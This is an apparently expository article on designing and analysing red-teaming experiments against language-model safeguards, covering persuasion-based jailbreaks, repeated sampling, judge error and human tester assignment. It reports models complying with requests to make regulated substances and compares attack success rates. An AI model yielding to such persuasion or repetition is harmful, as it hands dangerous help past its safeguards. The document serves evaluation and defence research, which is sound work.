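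Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 32 versions of each prompt, combining two system prompts, one prioritizing accuracy and one prioritizing pleasing the user, with every mix of four manipulative styles. The questions were harmless and multiple-choice, so the study didn't test safeguards. One style, "reality denial", pressed the model to ignore any evidence against the user's view. On average, it had no clear effect on how often Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a wrong answer the user suggested. But the study's estimates imply that it multiplied the odds of accepting the wrong answer by about 3.6 under the accuracy prompt and by about 0.4 under the pleasing prompt.

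Effects also differed between models. Ordering the model to obey more than doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of answering correctly but more than halved Qwen3-8B's. An and colleagues estimated how each style interacted with the system prompt, but not how the styles interacted with each other, although their design would have allowed it.

### The persuasion experiment

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind on harmful requests, published as *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (PNAS, May 2026). They tested seven principles from the psychology of persuasion, such as authority (people defer to experts) and unity (people favour members of their own group). For each principle, they wrote one persuasive prompt and one control of similar length, tone and context. The prompts asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash for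 help making one of six regulated substances. They ran each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. These figures appear to include partial help, since Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, describes the models as complying "in some capacity". The rates for each principle were:

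| Principle | Control | Persuasive | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Each row is a fair comparison between two texts. With 9,000 conversations per version, even the seven-point difference for liking has a standard error of only about 0.6 points, if we care only about these six substances and three models. Persuasion also increased compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

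Comparing one row with another is much harder, because the controls ranged from 19% to 57%, a spread more than twice the average effect of persuasion. The control for social proof was supposed to contain no persuasion, but it had a higher rate (57%) than the persuasive prompt for unity (45%). An attack log would include only the persuasive prompts. An analyst reading it would probably conclude that scarcity (63%) was more dangerous than unity, even though unity added more than twice as much relative to its own control as scarcity did.

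An attacker might sometimes do better by simply asking. Judging by the published examples, the control for commitment was the bare request, which worked 47% of the time. Four of the seven persuasive prompts worked less often than that. On average, the persuasive prompts worked only about four percentage points more often than the bare request, compared with 16 points more often than their own controls. The scene-setting in some of the prompts probably made the models more likely to refuse, and persuasion then partly offset that effect.

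Both comparisons are valid, but they estimate different effects. The 16 points are the effect of adding a persuasion principle to a prompt that already has a certain context. The four points are closer to what an attacker would gain by switching from a bare request to one of these prompts. A lab deciding which attacks to worry about also needs the second figure, which it can get by including the bare request as an extra arm of the experiment.

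The prompts were not a random sample of persuasive messages either. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance fell sharply when newer models detected a persuasion tactic, so they had to make some of the tactics subtler. The experiment therefore tested fairly well-disguised persuasion, and clumsy persuasion may have no effect or even reduce compliance.

### Topics from the middle of the range

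To choose the six substances, Meincke and colleagues listed candidates from US drug schedules and a federal list of regulated chemicals, grouped them by type, and tested how often the models complied with a plain request for each one. They then drew one substance per group from those that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with.

An effect is easier to detect when the baseline compliance rate is well above zero. In the pooled results, persuasion roughly doubled the odds of compliance. If it did so on every topic, a 40% compliance rate would rise to 57%, while a 1% rate would rise only to about 2%. With 500 runs per version, a lab would easily detect the first change but could easily miss the second.

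But it also means that the 16-point increase doesn't apply to harmful requests in general. The selection left out the most dangerous topics, where models refuse nearly every request. A rise from 1% to 2% on such a topic could matter more than the 16-point increase, since it would double the number of successful attacks.

A lab could get an average for all topics by sorting its full list by baseline compliance, sampling from every part of the range, and weighting each part by its share of the list. It would need many more runs on the topics that models almost always refuse.

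### The 2025 pilot

The PNAS experiment followed a pilot from July 2025. In that pilot, *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) held 28,000 conversations with one older model, GPT-4o mini. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Persuasion raised its compliance from 33% to 72%.

The effect was much smaller in the later experiment, and the researchers conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are more resistant. That may be true, but the comparison between the two studies is observational, and the requests, wordings and scoring changed along with the models. Running the pilot's prompts on the newer models, with reasoning switched on and off, would have been a better test.

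### The instruction experiment

Researchers can also randomize or vary the instructions given to an automated attacker. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* used five sets of instructions from real red-teaming exercises. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of specificity, from the general kind of harm to a single example, which produced 45 instruction sets. An attacker model wrote 100 attacks for each set, and an automated method refined them against five target models. Of the 22,500 resulting attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

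The attacker model still chose its own strategies, so the experiment measures the effect of the instructions, not of the strategies. With no human involved, a typical difference between kinds of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical difference between target models changed them by a factor of 1.31.

The researchers controlled the kind of harm and the level of specificity, so their evidence on both is experimental. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the broadest instructions, 16.1% with the intermediate ones and 17.3% with the most specific. They report the drop from broad to intermediate as highly significant, but it was 0.3 percentage points for autonomy, 1.5 for physical harm and 4.7 for psychological harm. The average drop is 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −3.5 to 7.8 if we treat these three harms as a sample of all those a red team might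 look for.

Making the instructions more specific also changed their topic. For physical harm, the intermediate instructions named one type of harm, and the most specific ones named a single example of that type. Success rates may have fallen because safeguards are unusually strong for that example, rather than because the instructions were more specific. Using ten examples of each type would help to separate the two explanations.

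The other findings concern features that nobody assigned:

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Included examples | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Defined the harm | 15.1% |
| No definition | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

Whether a set had examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five originals it came from. The researchers measured the length of the 45 sets after the rewriting and sorted them into three groups. They acknowledge that this part of their evidence is observational.

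The thousands of attacks provide little evidence about the effect of examples, because they all came from only five originals. The overall success rates imply that two of the five had examples. There are only ten ways to pick two originals out of five, so even if examples made no difference, the two with examples would have the highest average success rate of any pair about one time in ten. Those two may also have had clearer goals or a more aggressive tone. The same patterns appeared with a frontier model as attacker or target, but this doesn't rule out other differences between the originals, because the attacks came from the same five.

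A factorial design could have separated these features. It would require eight versions of each original, covering every combination of with or without examples, with or without definitions, and short or long form. That would make 40 instruction sets for one topic.

### Why more runs can't replace more topics

Repeating a conversation shows how a model usually responds to one request, but a strategy may work better on some topics than on others. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the unity prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for requests about one substance. The average increase for unity was 22 percentage points.

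Suppose the effect of a strategy varies between topics with a standard deviation of τ. A lab tests N randomly chosen topics, with R runs of each version per topic, and about a share p of the runs succeed. The standard error of the average effect is roughly:

√((τ² + 2p(1 − p)/R) / N)

How hard the topics are doesn't appear in the formula, except through p, because each topic is compared with itself. More runs reduce only the second term in the inner brackets, while more topics reduce both. If τ is 0.10 and p is 40%, the results are:

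| Topics | Runs per version of each topic | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 500 | 4.3 |
| 6 | unlimited | 4.1 |
| 60 | 50 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 10 | 1.4 |

Every design except the one in the second row uses 3,000 runs of each version. Treating those runs as independent would give a standard error of 1.3 points whatever the number of topics. With six topics, the 95% interval would then be less than a third as wide as it should be. Having few topics also widens the interval for a given standard error. The correct interval is about 11 points either way with six topics and 3.6 with 60.

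The persuasion experiment used six topics and 500 runs for each principle and model. If effects vary by ten points between substances, the 16-point effect is still well above the margin of error, so we can be fairly confident that persuasion would also work on other substances from the same middle range. The seven-point effects of liking and reciprocity might not carry over to them.

The effect of a prompt strategy could plausibly vary by about ten points across models and topics. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compared a mental-health chatbot called Ash with three GPT models on requests about self-harm, eating disorders and substance use, with and without a short stated purpose. When the purpose was added, the change in the rate of harmful responses ranged from −6 to +25 points. The standard deviation across the 12 combinations of model and topic was about nine points, though some of that variation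 was chance. With the purpose added, GPT-5.1 gave harmful responses more often on all three topics, and GPT-5.2 gave them less often on all three.

Studies of other tasks also find that repetition soon stops helping. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems. About 80% of the time, a model either passed all five runs of a problem or failed all five. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Harmful requests from the middle range probably give less consistent results, so repetition should help more for them.

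Messing (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on a general-knowledge test in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. A plan based on a small pilot put most of the budget into more questions. Asking each question three times instead gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge mattered more than questions or repeats. A pilot is therefore worth running before a lab decides how to spend its evaluation budget.

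Cost can justify many runs, because a new topic may need an expert to write it and check the answers. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs from the cost of a problem relative to the cost of a run. Adapted to a comparison of two versions, their formula is:

R = √((2p(1 − p)/τ²) × (cost of a topic / cost of one run of each version))

With the figures above, about 49 runs per version is best if a topic costs as much as 50 pairs of runs, and 500 is best only if it costs as much as 5,200 pairs. Meincke and colleagues had already tested every candidate substance, so including more of them would probably have cost little.

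Testing more topics helps only if the lab wants to generalize beyond the ones it tests. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a lab has a definitive list of 20 requests that its model must refuse, it can test all 20 and spend the rest of its budget repeating those tests, but if the 20 are examples of a larger danger, it should treat them as a sample.

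*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) makes the same point about the words and pictures that psychologists show to participants. The items don't have to be a perfectly random sample, but the analysis should allow for the fact that researchers could have chosen others. The same reasoning applies to AI models. A lab testing its own model can treat it as fixed, but Meincke and colleagues tested three models and describe susceptibility to persuasion as a property of language models in general.

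Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, propose that researchers define a population of topics, draw a random sample, and run the same experiment on each sampled topic. They used this method to study how party labels affect people's views on policies. They analysed the results with a hierarchical model, which estimates the average effect and the variation between topics together, and pulls noisy results for single topics towards the average. Suppose the average effect is 16 points, the standard deviation of true effects between topics (τ) is ten points, and each version gets 50 runs per topic. A topic with an observed effect of 30 points would get an estimate of about 23. This helps a lab avoid retraining its model on a topic that looked bad mostly by chance.

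### What else changes when a prompt changes

Adding a strategy to a prompt nearly always changes something else about the prompt. A role-play version is usually longer than a direct request, and it may be less clear or more polite. Any of these differences could affect whether the model complies.

Grammar can also affect whether a model refuses a request. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that a model refused harmful requests most often when they were phrased as commands (100%) or statements (98%). It also refused harmless requests most often in those two forms (25% for commands and 30% for statements). If a role-play prompt turns a command into a question, some of its apparent effect may come from the change in grammar.

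Researchers who study discrimination have a similar problem, because a name that suggests someone's race can also suggest how wealthy they are. Pashley and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 96 California lawyers received emails from supposed clients with names that suggested they were Black or white. The emails varied signs of income separately from the names. Lawyers answered 18 of 48 emails with white-sounding names and 9 of 48 with Black-sounding ones. The gap in reply rates was 25 percentage points for clients who seemed poor and 12.5 for those who seemed well off, but the sample was too small to show that the two gaps differed.

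A lab can vary length or tone separately from the strategy, but it doesn't always need to. When attackers switch to role-play, their prompts also get longer, so a lab measuring the effect of that switch can leave the extra length in. A lab deciding what to train the model against needs to find out whether a long prompt without role-play works just as well.

Control prompts also need care, because they can discourage the model from complying. In the pilot, the bare request for an insult worked 19% of the time, the control for unity 2%, and the persuasive prompt using unity 47%. Unity added 45 points relative to its control but 28 relative to the bare request. The control for social proof included a statement that few others had complied, yet it worked 90% of the time, probably because of something else in the prompt.

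### Several wordings for each strategy

Testing a strategy with only one pair of prompts can't separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of its wording. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating their results as a ranking of the seven principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one. The seven effects in the later experiment have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the effects of different wordings of a single principle vary that much, we would expect the same spread even if all seven principles worked equally well.

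Variation between wordings adds another term to the standard error. With W wordings, each used on every topic, and a standard deviation of ω between the effects of different wordings, it becomes roughly:

√(τ²/N + ω²/W + 2p(1 − p)/(N × W × R))

Suppose ω and τ are both 10 points, and the lab runs each version 3,000 times across 60 topics. With one wording, the standard error for the strategy in general is about 10 points. Using ten wordings, with five runs of each per topic, reduces it to about 3.6 points without adding runs.

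Many studies use only a few wordings. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* used three versions of its prompt because models can react to small changes. If ω is ten points, three versions still leave a standard error of almost six points from wording alone.

The lab should finalize the wording of its prompts before it sees how well they work. If it tries 20 role-play prompts and keeps the best three, but writes only three obfuscation prompts, role-play will have an unfair advantage. The lab can also ask people who don't know the results to check that each prompt is an example of its strategy.

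The prompt writers' skill can still affect the results. If the team's best writer prefers role-play, the role-play prompts will probably be better than the others. Having each writer produce the same number of prompts for every strategy prevents this, although writers may still be better at the strategies they have practised. Fixed prompts also don't adapt to a refusal as a human attacker would, so these experiments may underestimate the effectiveness of strategies that depend on several rounds of conversation.

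## Scoring success the same way in every arm

Random assignment makes the attackers and topics in each arm of an experiment comparable, but researchers still have to decide which answers count as successes. If their scoring favours one arm, the result will be wrong even if they randomized carefully.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, measured how much the choice of grader can change an estimated effect, using a randomized trial of literacy lessons with 5,494 American schoolchildren. Human graders' scores of the pupils' essays gave an estimated effect size of 0.44. When eight language models graded the same essays with the same rubric, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores didn't give the closest estimate of the effect.

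### What a success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability depends on the distribution of harmful requests, the conditions of the attack (such as what the attacker can see and how many tries they get) and the definition of success. If two studies differ on any of these, their success rates may not be comparable, even with huge samples.

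Some requests used to test safeguards may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a well-known evaluation that had reported success rates above 80% for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Of its ten political requests, they found only one where a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's rules. Seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Randomization doesn't fix this, because the harmless requests appear in every arm. If a fifth of the requests are harmless and the model always answers them, a 10-point effect on the harmful ones will look like 8 points.

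### How many tries count

Chouldechova and colleagues also examined a study in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new attack collected 392 answers to each request and needed only the best-scoring one to pass, while the older attack got a single answer. If a request has a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is:

1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98

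For a set of requests, the success rate after K tries is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is each request's chance of success per try. This rate depends on how p varies between requests as well as on its average. Suppose strategy A always works on 12% of requests and never on the rest, while strategy B has a 10% chance per try on every request. A is ahead after one try, but after 50 tries A is still at 12% and B is at 99.5%.

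Real attacks can switch places in the same way. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th. They also worked out how to predict the success rate after N tries from the rate r after a smaller number n:

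1 − (1 − r) × (n/N)^a

The exponent a is small when many requests have almost no chance of success, so extra tries help less. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 tries and a is 0.4, about 76% should succeed within 1,000. Predictions for 1,000 tries, based on results from 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The formula assumes independent tries, so it suits automated attacks better than attacks by people who learn from each refusal.

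Researchers can also count an attack as successful only if every try succeeds, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does to measure how reliable an attack is. The success rate under this rule falls as the number of tries increases. A request with a 90% chance of getting through on each try gets through on all ten tries only 35% of the time.

Much of a strategy's apparent effect may come from extra tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model, 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers highly random. They counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. The evaluation that supplied these requests had reported 31% for a single try, 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't directly comparable. But a lab that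 tries role-play 50 times per request needs a control arm that sends the plain request 50 times.

### How judge errors create differences

A judge can record a success in two ways: by correctly accepting a real success or by wrongly accepting a failure. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes the judge accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of failures it accepts. Then:

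expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two AI systems that both have a true rate of 0.5:

| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |
| Second system | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |

The judge makes the first system look 14 points easier to attack even though it is equally accurate on both systems, so checking only its overall accuracy would miss the problem.

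If the judge has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) in both arms of an experiment, the measured difference between two strategies is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). This is too small but has the right sign if the judge is better than chance. If the error rates differ between arms, the judge can create a difference where none exists. When attacks rarely succeed, false positives matter most. Suppose two strategies both have a true success rate of 2% and a TPR of 90%, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes for one strategy and 5% for the other. The measured success rates will be 2.8% and 6.7%.

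A judge's error rate could easily differ between strategies, because a strategy often changes the style of the answer as well as the chance of getting one. Role-play may produce dialogue, and obfuscation may produce garbled text of a kind rarely given to the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the choice of judge reversed which of two models had the higher success rate. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

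For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers from five attacks on four models, all of which an AI judge had flagged as harmful. They considered only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless answers. These judges did little better than chance on average, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic. They would have done better on a normal sample, which would include many obvious refusals, but the variation between attacks is still a concern for anyone comparing strategies. Using several judges may not help, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong.

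Judge errors also build up over repeated tries. If a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each failed try, independently of the others, there is a 39.5% chance that it will record at least one success in 50 failed tries. In one comparison from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest success rate could make up to 10,000 tries per request. It fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged answers that people considered harmful.

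### Eight attacks scored three ways

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small models, using the same 50 harmful requests. They scored the answers with a keyword check, which accepts anything without a listed refusal phrase, a trained classifier, and a larger language model following a written rubric. The average success rates across the three models were:

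| Attack | Keyword check | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked best of the eight attacks by the first two scoring methods and worst by the third, partly because 31 of one model's 50 final answers just translated the request back into English. Those answers contained no refusal phrase, but they gave no help either.

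Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the judges against independent human labels, so we can't tell how accurate the rubric scores are. Persuasion's top ranking is especially doubtful, because the same language model wrote the persuasive prompts and scored the answers. A lab should use a separate judge for the final scores if it can.

The ranking of two attacks on one model also reversed when both had the same limit on answers. Rewriting the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 answers per request, while the fictional scenario succeeded 32% of the time with one. When both could use at most five answers, rewriting succeeded 16% of the time and the fictional scenario 66%. Rewriting also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

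Nguyen and colleagues then retested the 50 plain requests, which used no attack, against Llama 2. When each request was tried once, none had succeeded by any of the three scoring methods. After 100 tries each, at a common default level of randomness, the success rate was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. One author read the answers and informally judged the rate to be about 42%. By the rubric, none of the eight attacks had exceeded 30% against this model, although none had collected more than 25 answers per request.

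These results support the idea that repetition alone can be a strong attack, but they also cast doubt on the 83% rate that Chouldechova and colleagues found. Their study used the same classifier, which in this later study gave a rate nearly twice as high as the human reading. Some of their 160 requests also weren't harmful. The true rate could therefore be far below 83%.

### Baselines and records

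Nguyen and colleagues recommend matching the baseline to the attack. If a strategy gets five answers per request, the lab should send the plain request five times with the same settings, and also report the result of a single try. Some attacks take more effort for the same number of answers because they need many extra calls to write and refine their prompts. The lab should count those calls separately.

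They also recommend saving every prompt and answer in order, including failed calls and retries, along with the judge's version, instructions and scores. A lab can then calculate success rates for different numbers of tries and rescore the answers if it finds a better judge. But if the first judge ended a session by declaring a success, the lab can't know what the attacker would have got next.

### Checking and correcting the judge

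Scorers shouldn't know which strategy produced an answer. The lab can show them the original request and the answer, but not the attack prompt, and mix answers from all arms in random order. An answer written in character would still suggest role-play, and an AI judge could still misread an unusual style.

People should therefore check a random sample from each arm, including answers the judge rejected. Checking only the accepted answers would reveal false positives but not missed successes. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), an AI model labelled job adverts as remote or not, and the ones it labelled remote passed a check. But it had missed better-paid remote jobs, so the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. A blind check of both groups corrected the error. A lab that uses AI to label strategies in an attack log could make the same mistake.

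Once the lab knows the judge's error rates, it can turn the earlier formula around, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems above, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, which are both 0.5.

In practice, the judge's error rates are also estimates. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, and about 200 human labels are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. But the judge in that example accepts 30% of answers, the same as its false positive rate, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval can extend only upward. If the judge had accepted 50% of answers, the interval from the same 200 labels would have been about 21 points wide.

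The lab also needs to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each arm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. The first model was actually 4.8 points better, but two AI judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points worse. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates increased those gaps to 33 and 22 points. Using separate error rates gave intervals too wide to be useful, because the judges were barely better than chance on the first model's answers.

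The method that worked best for Fiedler starts from the human scores and uses the judge only to refine them:

human-scored rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the human-scored answers)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor. This method got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size, putting it at 13 to 15 points.

A more accurate judge can save a lot of human scoring. Suppose two strategies each succeed about 20% of the time, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. In each arm, the judge alone scores 1,000 sessions, and people and the judge both score another 200. The estimated difference between the arms has a standard error of about 4.0 percentage points using only the human scores, 3.5 using the correction formula, and 2.6 using Fiedler's preferred method.

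### Grading answers instead of passing or failing them

Yes-or-no scoring can exaggerate small differences. Nguyen and colleagues used a rubric that scores a refusal as 0 and rates any other answer from 1 to 5 on both how specific and how convincing it is. The combined score is (specific + convincing − 2) / 8, and anything above 0.5 counts as a success. If every answer to one strategy gets 3 and 3, and every answer to another gets 3 and 4, their success rates are 0% and 100%. Their average scores, 0.5 and 0.625, describe the difference much more fairly.

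A simple cutoff can also hide large differences. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-level scale from outright refusal to full compliance, and counted level 3, partial compliance, as harmful. A strategy that moved every answer from level 3 to level 5 would not have changed the success rate. The persuasion experiment described earlier used three levels, which can at least separate partial from full help.

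A strategy that gets full compliance half the time and refusal the other half can have the same average score as one that gets partial help every time, but on a dangerous topic the first is probably much worse. A lab should therefore report the share of answers at each level and decide which level matters most before it sees the results. It still needs human checks in each arm, because a strategy's style can lead a judge to the wrong grade as easily as to the wrong verdict.

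## Assigning strategies to human attackers

A lab can learn how well a strategy works for attackers who adapt to refusals by recruiting testers, assigning each a strategy at random, and letting them write their own attacks. It should assign topics at random too, because some are much harder than others. Of the 85 jailbreak reports Anthropic counted as valid in its early classifier test, only four contained a reasonably detailed answer to the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest.

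### Balancing skill

In a small experiment, one group can end up with more skilled testers by chance. Suppose 20 experts and 20 novices take part, and experts succeed 30 percentage points more often. If the lab randomly assigns 20 of the 40 to strategy A and the rest to strategy B, about a third of the time one group will have at least 12 experts and the other at most eight. That imbalance alone would create a gap of six points or more. The lab can prevent this by blocking, which means randomizing experts and novices separately so that ten of each use A and ten of each use B.

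The lab has to measure skill before it assigns strategies, ideally with a test. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), a study of human hackers, a cybersecurity test decided who could take part and which division they joined. A short warm-up attack on an older model would probably suit safeguards better. Even a crude measure helps, because chance still decides who uses which strategy, so mislabelled skill only makes blocking less useful. In the analysis of a log, mislabelled skill leaves bias.

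Testers can vary a lot in experience. Anthropic received 800 applications for its programme and invited 405 people, including university professors, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. Applicants rated themselves as new, as part-time or hobbyist, or as full-time bug-bounty hunters, and most of those invited had some experience. A language model also scored their written answers for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic could have used either measure for blocking, which means grouping similar testers before randomly assigning strategies within each group, but it let testers choose their own strategies.

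Only about 183 of the 405 became active, which Anthropic defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. That definition is sensible for counting participants, but a lab comparing strategies should include everyone it assigned a strategy, even people who gave up early. If a strategy were so good that it rarely triggered the classifiers, its most successful users would not count as active.

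### Several strategies for each tester

In a crossover design, each tester uses several strategies in random order, with a new topic each time. Comparing each tester's results across strategies cancels out differences in skill, as it does in a log. Because the order is random, testers don't switch from strategy A to strategy B because A failed, as they might in a log.

Assigning strategies to human attackers is difficult because people learn. Suppose strategies A and B each succeed 20% of the time when a tester uses them first. Practice adds five percentage points in the second session. Using A first adds another six points to B, perhaps because the tester learned from A what the safeguards react to, while using B first adds only two points to A.

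| Order | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A: 20% | B: 20 + 5 + 6 = 31% |
| B, then A | B: 20% | A: 20 + 5 + 2 = 27% |

A averages 23.5% and B averages 25.5%. Each strategy comes second half the time, which cancels the practice effect but not the carry-over from one strategy to the other, so B looks two percentage points better than A.

In a drug trial, researchers can often wait for the first drug to leave the body before giving the second, but testers won't forget what they learned from their first strategy. The lab can analyze only the first sessions, which give the right answer here, but it then loses half the data and the comparison within each person. It should decide which analysis to use in advance, because a small study will often fail to detect real carry-over. If the lab expects a lot of carry-over, it should probably give each tester only one strategy.

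Three strategies have six possible orders. Using all six equally often ensures that each strategy comes first, second and third equally often and follows each of the others equally often.

### Experiments with human attackers so far

Few experiments seem to have assigned strategies to human attackers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which only 38 relied on people. The paper describes its own simulations as no substitute for studies with human participants.

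An early precedent comes from research on question answering. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either in the ordinary way or while trying to make a model answer wrongly. The aim was to learn which questions made better training data. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a varied set of unfamiliar ones.

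The closest match for AI safeguards is *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. The researchers randomly chose several features of each tester's instructions, including which safety rule to break, how adversarial to be (low, medium or high) and what kind of use to imitate. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group to target. Weidinger and colleagues call this "a kind of randomised factorial design".

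The experiment randomized mostly the goal, and testers still chose how to pursue it. Because testers didn't choose their targets, the experiment could answer questions that an open-ended exercise couldn't. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although race and gender separately made no significant difference. But members of the targeted group usually judged the conversations, and they were somewhat more likely than outsiders to see a violation, so some of the difference between groups may come from the judges.

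*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes an experiment that varied the attackers' tools. Its 92 participants tried to get GPT-3.5, now long out of date, to write a fake news story. Half rated themselves as novices and half as more expert. The researchers let half of each group use ChatGPT to help write their attacks, but they don't say whether they chose those people at random.

They scored each person's best result and found no significant effect of allowing ChatGPT. With 46 people in each condition, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also measured the effect of being allowed to use ChatGPT, not the effect of using it. If half the people allowed to use it hadn't, the effect of using it could have been twice as large.

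### When testers drift

Testers assigned to use role-play may switch to obfuscation when role-play stops working or gets boring. Their pay can encourage this. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes crowdworkers who reused one simple template with a few words changed, because finishing more tasks earned them more money. A bounty for any successful attack would similarly encourage testers to use whatever works. The lab could pay by the hour, as Weidinger and colleagues did, or pay bonuses only for successes with the assigned strategy.

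Some testers will drift anyway. Suppose a lab randomly assigns half its testers to A and half to B, and they fall into three types:

| Type of tester | Share | Success rate in the A group | Success rate in the B group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the assignment | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Always uses A | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Always uses B | 25% | 12% | 12% |
| Everyone | 100% | 27% | 21% |

The effect of assignment is the difference between the two groups as the lab originally formed them, whatever the testers went on to do:

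E[Y | assigned A] − E[Y | assigned B] = 27% − 21% = 6 points

In the A group, 75% of testers use A, compared with 15% in the B group. Assignment therefore raises the use of A by 60 percentage points. The effect among compliers, the people who use whichever strategy the lab assigns, is:

effect of assignment / difference in uptake = 6 / 0.60 = 10 points

This works because the other 40% of testers do the same thing in both groups, so the six-point difference comes entirely from the 60% who comply. The lab doesn't need to know which testers comply.

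Dropping the testers who drifted, or regrouping all the testers by the strategy they used, would bring back the main problem with attack logs, because the people who insist on A are better attackers than the people who insist on B. In this example, dropping those who drifted would leave a success rate of 32% in the A group and about 18% in the B group, a gap of 14 points. Regrouping would give a gap of 17 points.

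The ratio equals the effect among compliers only under certain assumptions, even if the lab randomized properly:

- Assignment affects success only by changing which strategy a tester uses.
- Nobody does the opposite of what the lab asks.
- Assignment really does change uptake.
- One tester's assignment doesn't affect another tester's result.

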